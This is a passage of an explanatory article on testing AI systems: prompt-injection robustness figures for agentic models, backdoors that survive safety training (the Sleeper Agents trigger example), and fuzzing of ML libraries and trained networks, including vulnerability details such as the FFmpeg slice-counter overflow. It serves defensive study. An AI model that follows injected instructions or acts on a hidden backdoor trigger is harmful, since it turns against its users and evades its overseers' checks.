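| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. The attacks were fixed, as in the test that made Gemini 2.5 look much safer than it was. Scores from different versions of the benchmark are also not comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% here but 27.0% in OpenAI's system card, which used a larger set with more recent attacks. Astra's 8.5% therefore cannot be compared with the 2.0% for Opus 5.

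Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who refine their methods. The coding and computer use tests used Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan, while the internal browser test used attacks by professional testers. All the figures below are for models that reason before answering.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, successful attempts | Opus 5, successful attempts | Opus 5, scenarios broken | Opus 5 with safeguards, scenarios broken |
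| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Two settings can have nearly the same attack success rate per attempt but very different weaknesses. In coding, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.56%), and a persistent attacker succeeded in a third of the scenarios. In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successes came from a single scenario.

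The coding result probably overstates Opus 5's robustness, because Anthropic tested it with attacks that Shade had developed against earlier models. In the computer-use test, Shade optimised its attacks directly on the test cases. Anthropic argues that both tests favour the attacker in one respect, since real attackers cannot practise on the exact task they will face and would be easier to detect after many failed attempts.

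No attack on Mythos 5 succeeded in the browser test with safeguards on, and The Decoder suggests on that basis that the problem may be solved. However, the test had only 129 scenarios, so attacks could still succeed in about 2% of similar scenarios. Much of the result is also due to the safeguards, which inspect the material that reaches the model and block dangerous actions. They reduced the attack success rate from 29.7% to zero for Mythos 5 and from 31.5% to 0.08% for Opus 4.8. (VentureBeat gives 0.5% for Opus 4.8 with safeguards, a figure from the model's May system card.) In a browser test by Anthropic that allowed 100 attempts per environment, safeguards reduced the rate for the older Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

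Newer models are not always more robust, and a model that resists attacks in one setting may not do so in another. Mythos 5 was far weaker than Sonnet 5 in the browser test without safeguards, where attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 0.93% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test. But when it operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% for 200 attempts (57.1% with safeguards), according to VentureBeat.

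Google has published less. According to VentureBeat, its model card for Gemini 3 gives no absolute success rates for the different settings. Anthropic's comparison included Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that model had been a target in the competition that supplied the attacks, so its score is not comparable with the others. VentureBeat also points out that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models score too well on it.

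Prompt injection became harder in these tests during 2026, but the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training, because they describe finished models and developers change many other things between releases.

### Backdoors that survive adversarial training

Adversarial training can correct only the failures it finds, and a backdoor may stay hidden until someone supplies the right trigger. The best-known test is the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, in which researchers planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with safety training. One backdoor made the model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* notes that adversarial training did not reliably remove such behaviour and could even strengthen it.

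Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves on 99% of prompts with a trigger and on 5% of prompts that merely resemble it. Testers who do not know the trigger find some of the failures on similar prompts, and training teaches the model to behave well on those prompts. The model can learn to do this by distinguishing the trigger from similar prompts more accurately. The testers then find no failures, but the model still misbehaves on 99% of prompts with the trigger.

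Latent adversarial training may help remove a hidden behaviour even when the defender doesn't know its trigger. If the harmful behaviour depends on a pattern of activations, a search may produce that pattern without the words that would cause it, and training can then teach the model to behave well despite it. Casper and colleagues proposed their method partly for hidden behaviour of this kind. The later work on targeted latent training reports that adding it to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, improved the removal of backdoors.

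Researchers who run such experiments know the trigger, so they can enter it to check whether the backdoor is gone. A developer who has downloaded a model from someone else does not know the trigger, and would find it hard to confirm even a successful removal.

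## Fuzzing the libraries that run the model

Even a model with no backdoor depends on the code that runs it. In the sign service, that code is mainly the file parser and the numerical library.

Many modern fuzzers are coverage-guided: they choose inputs according to which parts of the program each one runs. To test the image parser, an engineer compiles it with extra instructions that record every branch it takes. A branch is one of the paths the program can choose between, such as accepting or rejecting a header. The engineer also supplies a few ordinary image files, called seeds. The fuzzer takes a file from its queue, alters some of the bytes and runs the parser on the result. If the parser takes a branch it hasn't taken before, the fuzzer adds the altered file to the queue as a starting point for further changes. If the parser crashes, the fuzzer saves the file for the engineer. Otherwise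 it discards the file and tries another change.

The feedback matters because random changes alone rarely produce a file that passes the parser's checks. Suppose the parser rejects every file that does not begin with four particular bytes. A fuzzer that guessed all four at once would need about 4.3 billion attempts on average (256⁴). If the parser compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to a new branch, so a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps that file and only has to find the next byte. This takes about 256 attempts per byte, or roughly 1,000 in total, and a few times more if the fuzzer also has to discover which byte to change.

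A program that writes outside its own memory does not always crash, so engineers often add a sanitizer, a tool that checks memory accesses while the program runs and reports illegal ones. This lets the fuzzer detect memory errors reliably.

### Turning bytes into tensors

A fuzzer produces strings of bytes, which an image parser can read directly, but the functions of a numerical library take tensors. A tensor is a grid of numbers with any number of dimensions. It has a shape, which is the size of each dimension, and a data type, such as 32-bit decimal numbers or 8-bit whole numbers. Before fuzzing can start, someone has to write a harness, the code that turns the fuzzer's output into valid calls to the program under test. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, Naziri and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,576 functions in PyTorch and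 1,452 in TensorFlow that could each have a harness.

One of their examples is PyTorch's fmod, which calculates the remainder of a division for every number in a tensor. The harness reads the fuzzer's bytes in order:

| Bytes | What the harness does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First byte, 19 | Takes the remainder after division by 12 | Data type 7, 32-bit decimals |
| Second byte, 10 | Takes the remainder after division by 4 | Two dimensions |
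| Next 8 bytes | Reads two numbers and reduces each to less than 16 | Shape 3 × 4 |
| Next 48 bytes | Reads four bytes for each number | The 12 values |

Because the harness takes remainders, any byte produces a legal choice. If the fuzzer changes the first byte from 19 to 20, the data type becomes 8-bit whole numbers, and the 12 values use 12 bytes instead of 48. If it changes the second byte from 10 to 11, the tensor gains a third dimension, and four bytes that held a value now give the size of that dimension. With this harness, the fuzzer found a large negative number that crashes fmod, and PyTorch's developers confirmed the bug.

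Most functions are harder to call than fmod. TensorFlow's Conv2D, which slides a small filter across a picture, needs two tensors with four dimensions each. One dimension of the filter must match one of the picture, and the call must include four step sizes, the first and last of which are 1. If a harness randomly gave each tensor between zero and four dimensions, and each dimension one of 16 sizes, only about one call in 400 would have the right number of dimensions and a matching size, even before counting errors in the step sizes. The library would reject the other calls immediately, so the fuzzer would mostly test the input checks.

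### Four ways to find useful calls

*IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) avoids handwritten harnesses by fuzzing the kernels, the C++ functions that do a library's computation. C++ programmers must declare the type of every argument, so IvySyn can read from the source code that a kernel takes, say, two tensors and a whole number. It inserts code into each kernel and runs the library's existing tests. When a test reaches a kernel, the inserted code calls that kernel repeatedly with other values of the same types, such as empty tensors, tensors with up to 15 dimensions and very large or negative numbers. For each crash, IvySyn tries to write a short Python program that causes the same crash through a function that users can call.

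IvySyn, which does not use coverage, found more crashes than Atheris, Google's coverage-guided fuzzer. On 308 TensorFlow kernels, IvySyn found a median of 71 crashes in about nine hours. Atheris found 35, or 59 in about 85 hours when Christou and colleagues gave it IvySyn's type information. Knowing the types therefore seems to have helped more than knowing the coverage. The comparison somewhat favours IvySyn, though, because its designers chose the extreme values after studying about 240 earlier TensorFlow vulnerabilities.

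In *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries* (2023), Shiri Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues traced the causes of 376 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow and PyTorch and turned them into rules for their fuzzer, Orion. Many of the failures came from incompatible arguments, so one rule changes the dimensions of the tensors in a call. Orion used it to pass a three-dimensional and a two-dimensional tensor to a TensorFlow function that requires both to have two dimensions, and the function crashed with a memory fault instead of returning an error message. Orion deliberately breaks the documented requirements, while most harnesses try to satisfy them. Thorough testing needs both kinds of call, because valid ones reach the computation and invalid ones test the checks that run before it.

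Qin and colleagues had a language model write the harnesses. Their tool, FlashFuzz, gives the model a template, some helper functions and the documentation of the function under test. If the harness does not compile, FlashFuzz sends a description of the problem back to the model for another attempt. FlashFuzz produced working harnesses for 1,151 PyTorch functions and 662 TensorFlow functions. An ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer then used these harnesses.

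FlashFuzz doesn't use a language model once fuzzing begins, so it runs much faster than TitanFuzz, an earlier tool in which a language model writes every test. Given ten minutes for each of 643 TensorFlow functions, FlashFuzz ran 59 million inputs and TitanFuzz ran 111,000, but they covered almost the same number of branches. FlashFuzz found 25 distinct crashes and TitanFuzz found 13, with only one in common, so each tool missed many crashes.

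Better harnesses do not always find more bugs. When Qin and colleagues left the documentation out of the prompt, the share of valid TensorFlow calls fell from 93% to 61%, but the fuzzer still found nine crashes in 100 functions. It found none without the helper functions.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, expressed the requirements as equations. For a filter that slides across a picture, the height of the output is

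$$H_{\text{out}} = \frac{H_{\text{in}} + 2P - D(K-1) - 1}{S} + 1,$$

where $H_{\text{in}}$ is the height of the input, $P$ the number of blank rows added at each edge, $K$ the height of the filter, $D$ the spacing between its elements and $S$ the step size. A program called a constraint solver looks for values that satisfy all such equations. One solution is an input of 128 rows with $P = 1$, $K = 5$, $D = 1$ and $S = 1$, which produces an output of 126 rows. GPU-Fuzz then forbids one of these values, so the solver has to look elsewhere for the next solution. Every call it generates this way should be valid, but two experts needed about a month to write 45 constraints for 13 families of operations.

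### Reported, confirmed and fixed

The four studies report their results differently, so their totals are easy to misread. A CVE number identifies an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of security flaws.

| Fuzzer | Study | Found or reported | Confirmed by developers | Fixed | CVE numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IvySyn | Christou and colleagues | 184 crashes | 61 | 61 | 39 |
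| Orion | Shiri Harzevili and colleagues | 135 | 76 | 7 | – |
| FlashFuzz | Qin and colleagues | 47 | 41 | 8 | – |
| GPU-Fuzz | Li and colleagues | 13 | 12 | 1 | – |

Qin and colleagues claim 42 new bugs, of which 41 were confirmed and one was still awaiting a reply. Developers rejected four other reports, and one was a duplicate. Li and colleagues list 13 distinct bugs in three libraries, seven of them in PyTorch. In a comparison with another tool, however, they report that GPU-Fuzz found an average of 106 bugs per four-hour run on PyTorch alone. That figure presumably counts many inputs that trigger the same fault.

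These totals don't show which fuzzer is best, because the tools searched different functions in different versions of the libraries. CVE counts are even harder to compare, because they depend on how each project handles its reports. According to Christou and colleagues, TensorFlow received more than 280 CVE numbers for memory errors in 2021 and 2022. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues found only four for PyTorch in total. PyTorch may be somewhat safer, but all four fuzzers found bugs in it, so a difference that large is probably due more to record-keeping than to safety.

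The bugs also vary in severity. IvySyn produced Python programs for 135 of its 184 crashes. In 76 of these, the library stopped itself after a failed check or made an arithmetic error such as dividing by zero. An attacker could use these crashes to take a service down but not to corrupt its memory. The other 59 were memory faults. Christou and colleagues analysed 55 of them with a sanitizer and judged that 28 could only cause a crash, while 27 might let an attacker read or overwrite memory.

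Five of the 13 bugs that GPU-Fuzz found corrupted the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) without a crash or error message to alert the operator, and only a sanitizer revealed them. One occurs when a program requests an output with 67,108,607 columns from a pooling function, which shrinks a picture by averaging neighbouring pixels. The function then writes past the end of its memory.

### Whether an attacker can reach the bug

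All four fuzzers call library functions directly, which an attacker usually can't do. In the sign service, an attacker controls the pixels of an upload, but the service's own code sets the shape of the tensor. The attacker therefore can't trigger a bug that requires a tensor with 15 dimensions, even if the bug has a CVE number. Services that let users choose more of the input, or run their own models, are more exposed. Christou and colleagues give the example of IBM's Watson Discovery, which uses TensorFlow internally. IBM has warned its customers that an attacker could exploit TensorFlow flaws by sending the service a crafted request. IvySyn does not test attacks through Watson Discovery or through any inference server (the program that receives requests and passes them to a model), so its results cannot show how many of the bugs it found a remote attacker could exploit.

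File parsers are easier to reach, because an attacker only has to upload a file. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) used American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a coverage-guided fuzzer, to test OpenCV, a widely used computer vision library. They found two memory errors in its image processing, one of which could let an attacker run code on the machine. They also found a similar flaw in libarchive, which unpacks archives for Malheur, a tool that groups malware by its behaviour. At the time, every version of Linux and OS X included libarchive.

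AFL produced 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV. As a possible defence, Stevens and colleagues tried to open each image with a second library first and rejected those that would not open. Only seven got through, or 0.22% (the paper prints 0.0022%). The check adds little work, but the second library also parses images and may have its own bugs.

### Silent bugs and two answers that nearly agree

A silent bug is an implementation bug that gives a wrong result without a crash or error message. A sanitizer can detect it if it involves an illegal memory access, but not if the code does the wrong calculation. To find such errors, testers often use differential testing, in which they run the same operation in two ways and compare the results. Numerical libraries suit this method well because they usually have one version of each function for CPUs and another for GPUs.

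If an operation returns 1.0000 on the CPU and 0.9998 on the GPU, one of them may have a bug, or both may be working correctly. Computers round after each step, so the order of the steps affects the result. For example, if a program adds 1 to 16,777,216 twice in 32-bit floating point, the sum rounds back to 16,777,216 each time. If it adds the two 1s together first, the total is 16,777,218. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, so it often uses a different order from a CPU.

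The tester must therefore choose a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement. Qin and colleagues used a relative tolerance of 1% and an absolute tolerance of 0.001, in line with earlier studies. The two results above differ by 0.0002, or 0.02%, so they would pass, and a real bug of this size would go unnoticed. A tolerance of 0.0001 would catch it but also raise many false alarms about rounding. No single tolerance suits every function. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so a difference of 0.0002 is suspiciously large for one multiplication but may be normal for a sum of thousands of products calculated at reduced precision.

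Developers rejected some of FlashFuzz's PyTorch reports because they considered the difference between CPU and GPU results acceptable. Comparing the two is still useful, since 14 of the 42 bugs FlashFuzz found were inconsistencies between them. These inconsistencies are easiest to judge when they don't depend on a numerical tolerance. For example, with one data layout, TensorFlow's BiasAdd function accepts a two-dimensional tensor on the CPU but crashes on the GPU.

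### Transferring known silent bugs

Differential testing misses any bug that affects both versions in the same way. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues instead looked for new silent bugs that resemble old ones (*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, 2026). Their tool, TransFuzz, started from 7,466 PyTorch bug reports. For each report, a language model identified the faulty function, the circumstances in which it failed and the check that revealed the failure. TransFuzz then searched for functions with a similar purpose, and a language model adapted the circumstances and the check to each one.

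One of the old reports concerned a function that checks whether an NVIDIA GPU supports a particular number format. On a machine without such a GPU, the function raised an error instead of returning false. TransFuzz transferred the test to the equivalent function for Intel hardware and found that it also behaved wrongly when the hardware was missing. Comparing CPU and GPU results would not have revealed either bug.

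The transferred check may not make sense for the new function. One old bug made PyTorch give different results for $a \times b$ and $b \times a$, which is always wrong. The same check raises a false alarm for remainders, since 7 divided by 3 leaves 1 and 3 divided by 7 leaves 3. TransFuzz therefore has a language model review each alarm in several steps, one of which is to decide whether the check could fail on a function that works correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a set of alarms, 28% of which were real bugs. When they simply asked a language model which alarms were real, 31% of those it picked were, hardly better than accepting every alarm. The step-by-step review raised this share to 66%.

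TransFuzz found 79 previously unknown bugs, of which 31 were silent and 48 were crashes. The silent bugs were all in PyTorch, and 23 of them had been there for more than three years. Comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 30 of the 31. About 29% of TransFuzz's silent bug reports were false alarms, which is tolerable for a search that cost $89 in language model fees.

Not all of the 31 bugs would affect a model's predictions. Seven are misleading messages, and 14 belong to a broad category of functions that do not work as expected, including several that set random seeds. Four are wrong outputs and one is a wrong gradient, which could disrupt training. Of the 12 bugs that received CVE numbers, 11 were crashes and the other was a silent bug in how PyTorch saves and reloads a component of a model.

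One false alarm shows how hard these judgements can be. PyTorch can run a model step by step or compile it first for speed, and TransFuzz found that the two methods gave different gradients for the same function. PyTorch's developers marked the report as high priority, but after several rounds of discussion they concluded that the compiler's optimisations had caused an acceptable numerical difference.

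### A missed face turned into a crash

A fuzzer that looks for crashes will miss a wrong prediction, because the program returns it like any other result. Stevens and colleagues addressed this by making the program crash when its prediction was wrong, a method they call steered fuzzing. They started with OpenCV's face detection program and a head-and-shoulders photograph in which it found the face. After the detection step, they added code that wrote to an invalid memory address if the program had found no face. They also intercepted real crashes in the image parser and made the program exit normally, so that the fuzzer, AFL, would not record them. AFL needed no changes, and any crash it recorded meant that the program had missed the face.

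After 10.1 million mutations, AFL produced a valid JPEG file in which OpenCV detected no face. Google Photos displayed the file correctly, with the face clearly visible. The method worked in all five trials, and the files passed the check that had rejected nearly all of the crashing images.

A bug in OpenCV's rendering code caused this failure, although it looks like an adversarial example. OpenCV rendered the picture incorrectly, so the detector never received the face that a person would see. The attack does not depend on what the detector has learned, and the developers can prevent it by fixing the renderer. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, an engineer can decode the file with another library and give the resulting pixels to the same detector. If the detector now finds the face, the fault is in the first library.

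Steered fuzzing does not make this distinction, because the added code also causes a crash when the fuzzer has damaged the picture so badly that no face remains. A person still has to look at the result. AFL's feedback is also less useful for a model than for a parser, because a parser has many branches to discover, while a typical neural network runs nearly the same code for every picture. Researchers have therefore tried neuron coverage as a substitute.

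Stevens and colleagues used the same method on Malheur, this time adding code that crashed the program whenever it was about to overwrite its table of features, the numbers it uses to compare malware samples. They found that one corrupt archive could alter the entries for other people's files and so change how Malheur grouped them. An attacker who can only submit an altered picture cannot affect other users' inputs in this way. For the demonstration, they had to switch off a standard protection that randomises memory addresses, so a real attacker would need a way around it. Steered fuzzing found no rounding error in Malheur large enough to change a grouping.

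They found seven bugs: three in OpenCV, two in Malheur, one in libarchive and one in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. AFL did not work with Python, so they found the scikit-learn bug by reading the code.

Three of the seven bugs received CVE numbers, all for crashes or for letting an attacker run code. The bugs that only caused wrong predictions or groupings received none, and maintainers labelled many of the reports WONTFIX, meaning they did not intend to fix them. Stevens and colleagues conclude that people misunderstood the threat, but they also raise a more charitable explanation for some of the refusals, which is that OpenCV would run more slowly if it had to handle invalid files that an application could have filtered out. This does not excuse the missed face, because that file was valid. OpenCV's maintainers had acknowledged all three of the library's bugs by January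 2016 and planned to address them, but the bugs were still there when the paper appeared.

### A flaw that coverage did not reveal

Code coverage records whether a line has run, but not whether it has run with the values that make it fail. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind in FFmpeg. FFmpeg decodes video and images for nearly every major service that handles video, and is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw by examining the source code and running the program.

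The flaw is in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into one or more slices, and the decoder keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. Each entry has 16 bits, so its largest possible value is 65,535, which the decoder also uses to mark positions that belong to no slice. This causes no trouble with ordinary video, which has only a few slices per frame.

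An attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices. The decoder numbers them from zero, so the last one is number 65,535, which is also the marker for an empty position. When the decoder processes a block from that slice at the edge of the frame, it checks whether the neighbouring position belongs to the same slice. The marker matches the slice number, so the decoder treats the nonexistent neighbour as real and writes outside its memory.

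Ordinary videos also run this comparison, so a coverage report would list the line as tested. A sanitizer would have caught the illegal write, but no fuzzer had produced a frame that caused it. The fuzzer could build on each correct guess at the four header bytes because each one led to a new branch. Here, a fuzzer that looks only for new branches would not keep a frame with 300 slices and add more, because that frame reaches the same branches as a frame with three.

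Fuzzers can partly compensate by trying extreme values whether or not they increase coverage. Tensors filled with extreme values caused 25 of the 135 crashes that IvySyn reproduced in Python. But the fuzzer only has to put a large number into an argument to cause such a crash, whereas triggering the FFmpeg flaw would require it to construct a frame that actually contains 65,536 slices.

The marker dates from 2003, and a 2010 rewrite of the code turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues write that the flaw has since been "missed by every fuzzer and human who has reviewed the code". They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison, and they cannot know whether someone found the flaw and kept it secret, but it did remain in the code for 16 years. They do not consider it critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes out of bounds and would be difficult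 to exploit.

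## Fuzzing the trained model

Code coverage gives little guidance to a fuzzer testing a neural network, because almost every input runs the same code. The program multiplies matrices and applies a simple function to each result, and most of its branches depend on the sizes of the matrices, which are the same for every image. A stop sign, a speed limit sign and an adversarial example all produce the same coverage.

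*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage, the share of lines that a set of inputs runs, for 15 networks that do five jobs, including reading digits, steering a car and detecting malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of Python code for all 15 networks, and a single input was enough for most of them.

They proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network, and it outputs one number for each input. Let $N$ be the set of neurons, $T$ the set of test inputs and $t$ a threshold. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds the threshold for at least one test input:

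$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\big|\{\,n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \ \text{for some } x \in T\,\}\big|}{|N|}.$$

With a threshold of 0.75 and outputs scaled between 0 and 1, the same ten inputs covered at most 33.1% of the neurons in any network, and 1.5% or less in the three ImageNet networks. This leaves a fuzzer many neurons to activate, but neuron coverage is a useful target only if inputs that activate new neurons are more likely to reveal failures.

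### A failure that adds no coverage

Suppose a network has four neurons and the threshold is 0. One test picture activates neurons 1 and 2, and another activates neurons 2 and 3. Together they activate three of the four, so neuron coverage is 75%.

The first picture is a stop sign, and it makes neuron 1 output 1.0 and neuron 2 output 0.4. The network classifies a picture as a stop sign if the first output minus twice the second is above zero, and here the result is 0.2. A slight change to the picture moves the outputs to 0.9 and 0.5. The result falls to −0.1 and the network misclassifies the picture, but the same two neurons are active, so coverage stays at 75%.

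A fuzzer that happened to generate this picture would still report it, because it checks each answer separately from coverage. But the coverage measure doesn't direct the fuzzer to search near the first picture. A tester could also reach 100% by adding a picture of random noise that activates neuron 4, without learning anything more about how the model handles stop signs.

Full coverage can be very easy to reach. Sekhon and Fleming (2019, *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*) reached it on LeNet-1, a small digit-recognition network, with two inputs at a threshold of 0, because most inputs activate every neuron. They found many more failures after reaching full coverage.

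### Searching for disagreement

DeepXplore tests several models that do the same job. It starts with an unlabelled picture on which they all agree, and picks one model at random to be the odd one out. It then changes the picture step by step to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

Here $c$ is the answer the models agreed on, $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to it, and model $j$ is the one meant to disagree. The last term, $f_n(x)$, is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts.

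Suppose three models each give "stop sign" a probability of 0.90, and the chosen neuron outputs 0. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the total is 0.90 + 0.90 − 0.90 + 0 = 0.90. After DeepXplore darkens the picture, the first two models give 0.85 and 0.80, the third gives 0.40, and the neuron outputs 2. The total rises to 0.85 + 0.80 − 0.40 + 0.20 = 1.45. If the third model now gives another sign a higher probability than "stop sign", DeepXplore saves the picture and moves on to the next one.

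Every term has a gradient with respect to the pixels, so the search works much like PGD. It differs mainly in the changes it allows. DeepXplore can lighten or darken the whole picture, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black specks that imitate dirt on a lens. When it tests detectors of malicious Android apps, it can only add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components, so the app keeps working.

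From 2,000 starting inputs, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network, taking about a second per disagreement on a laptop with a graphics card. In the best-known example, a driving network correctly steered left on one picture of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

The neuron coverage term contributed less to this than its prominence suggests. Pei and colleagues ran the search on handwritten digits three times with the term and three times without. The term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They considered the reduction worthwhile because the pictures became 7% to 30% more diverse, and many disagreements can share a single cause. But they measured diversity as the total pixel change from the starting picture, so the pictures had changed more, but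 it is unclear whether they revealed different faults.

### Searching for novelty

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) keeps the loop of an ordinary fuzzer but replaces its coverage rule. It adds random noise to a picture, runs the network on it, and records the outputs of some neurons, often only those in the last layer or two, as a list of numbers. If the distance between this list and the most similar one recorded so far exceeds a set limit, TensorFuzz keeps the noisy picture as a starting point for further changes.

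In the four-neuron example, the original stop sign gave outputs of 1.0 and 0.4. With a limit of 0.5, TensorFuzz keeps a picture that gives 0.4 and 0.9, because its distance from the original is 0.78. The misclassified picture gave 0.9 and 0.5, a distance of 0.14, so TensorFuzz would report the wrong answer but would not use the picture to look for more. Unlike neuron coverage, this rule accounts for how strongly each neuron responds, but it still favours unusual pictures, and adversarial examples need not be unusual.

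In the first experiment, Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation that could return "not a number", the result of operations such as dividing zero by zero. No picture in the dataset produced this result. In all ten runs, TensorFuzz found a picture that did, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples.

For the second, they took a normally trained digit classifier and reduced its numbers from 32 bits to 16, as developers do to run models on phones. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test pictures. TensorFuzz then found disagreements near 70% of the pictures it started from, while random search with the same number of changes found no new ones. However, TensorFuzz could change each pixel by up to 0.4 of the brightness range, more than the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues allowed for digits.

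Both experiments concern arithmetic more than what the network had learned. The first fault was in the code, although only certain combinations of inputs and weights exposed it, and the second came from a change of number format. The experiments are good evidence that fuzzing can find numerical problems in a trained model, but much weaker evidence that it can find ordinary wrong answers, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit sign.

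### Experiments on whether coverage matters

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested the assumption that networks with higher coverage are more robust. They trained 25 networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and attacked each with three methods. They then retrained each network three times, adding the adversarial examples from a different method each time, which gave them 100 networks in total. They calculated eight coverage measures and two kinds of robustness score for each network. One of the robustness scores, CLEVER, estimates how large a change to an input must be to alter the network's answer. The work took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time.

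The study compared the measures using Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Neuron coverage and CLEVER had a τ between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29 (and ignoring ties), the network with higher coverage was the less robust one in about 65% of pairs. The only measure that correlated positively with robustness counts neurons pushed above their highest output in training. The correlation was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10.

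This result is less informative about testing than the title suggests, because Dong and colleagues measured the coverage of the same standard test pictures on different networks, whereas a tester has one network and must choose between sets of pictures. In a second analysis, which is closer to that choice, they tested whether adversarial examples that raised coverage more also led to larger gains in robustness after retraining. They again found no positive correlation for any measure, though with 42 retrained networks for digits and 33 for CIFAR-10, they could have missed a weak one. The correlations also varied with the type of network, and one family often showed the opposite pattern to the others.

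Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a more direct experiment in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term that rewards activating more neurons to two well-known attack algorithms, so they could raise coverage while keeping the rest of the attack the same. In most of their configurations, higher coverage went with fewer failures and less natural pictures. The network's answers were also more concentrated in a few classes, a bad sign in a set of tests that is supposed to be varied. The drop in failures matches DeepXplore, where the coverage term also reduced the number of disagreements. A likely reason is that a step chosen to activate a neuron is often not the step that would best change the answer.

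*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the many failures that coverage-guided tools find to their search, which usually targets wrong answers, rather than to coverage. Its preliminary experiments found adversarial examples throughout the space that coverage measures divide, however finely they divide it. If that holds generally, a tool that searches for wrong answers would find them with or without a coverage target.

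*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicates a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues, which compared coverage-driven test generation with gradient attacks. The replication adds a larger network, higher-resolution images and more ways of generating tests. It confirms that the coverage-driven methods were less effective than gradient attacks at finding failures and at making networks more robust.

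### Finer measures of coverage

Supporters of coverage can reply that these experiments mostly show the flaws of a crude measure. DeepXplore prompted many proposals for other measures, which researchers were still working on in 2026. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compared several of them on the same networks and standard test images.

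| Measure | What the tests must produce | LeNet-1, digits | ResNet20, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | An output above 0 from each neuron | 100% | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | An output above 0.75 from each neuron | 23.81% | 13.99% |
| Multisection coverage, 10 sections | An output in each tenth of each neuron's range in training | 95.0% | 98.75% |
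| Multisection coverage, 1,000 sections | An output in each thousandth of that range | 60.23% | 71.16% |
| Boundary coverage | Outputs above and below that range for each neuron | 0.87% | 5.55% |

Multisection coverage can register the failure in the four-neuron example. If neuron 2's output ranged from 0 to 1 in training and that range is divided into tenths, a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the output into a new section. But any harmless change of the same size would count too. Using finer sections registers more of both kinds of change, so a higher score still doesn't show that the tests came closer to a wrong answer.

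Sekhon and Fleming proposed a measure that takes two neurons in one layer and one in the next, and requires the tests to produce every on-off combination of each pair among the three. Ten random digits scored 8.9% on this measure and 30.5% on neuron coverage. After 550 generated tests, the scores were 31% and 98.5%.

The new measure is clearly harder to satisfy, and 483 of the 550 tests produced a disagreement between networks. However, Sekhon and Fleming used the same kind of gradient search as DeepXplore, which had already found disagreements easily. They did not report how many disagreements the search finds when it targets plain neuron coverage, so the high rate may have nothing to do with the new measure.

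Usman and colleagues suggest calculating several measures together and counting how many tests activate each neuron, since nearly every test activates nearly all of them. They add that the most effective measure may differ between models and tasks. That is a fair argument for further research, but a developer would already have to know a model's failures to find out which measure predicts them.

Some measures are also hard to apply to language models. Odena and Goodfellow object that several earlier measures assume a particular type of neuron or a simple stack of layers, and don't obviously extend to attention, the mechanism modern language models use to relate words to one another. The distance rule in TensorFuzz needs only a list of numbers from inside the model, so it can be used more widely.

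### Deciding that an answer is wrong

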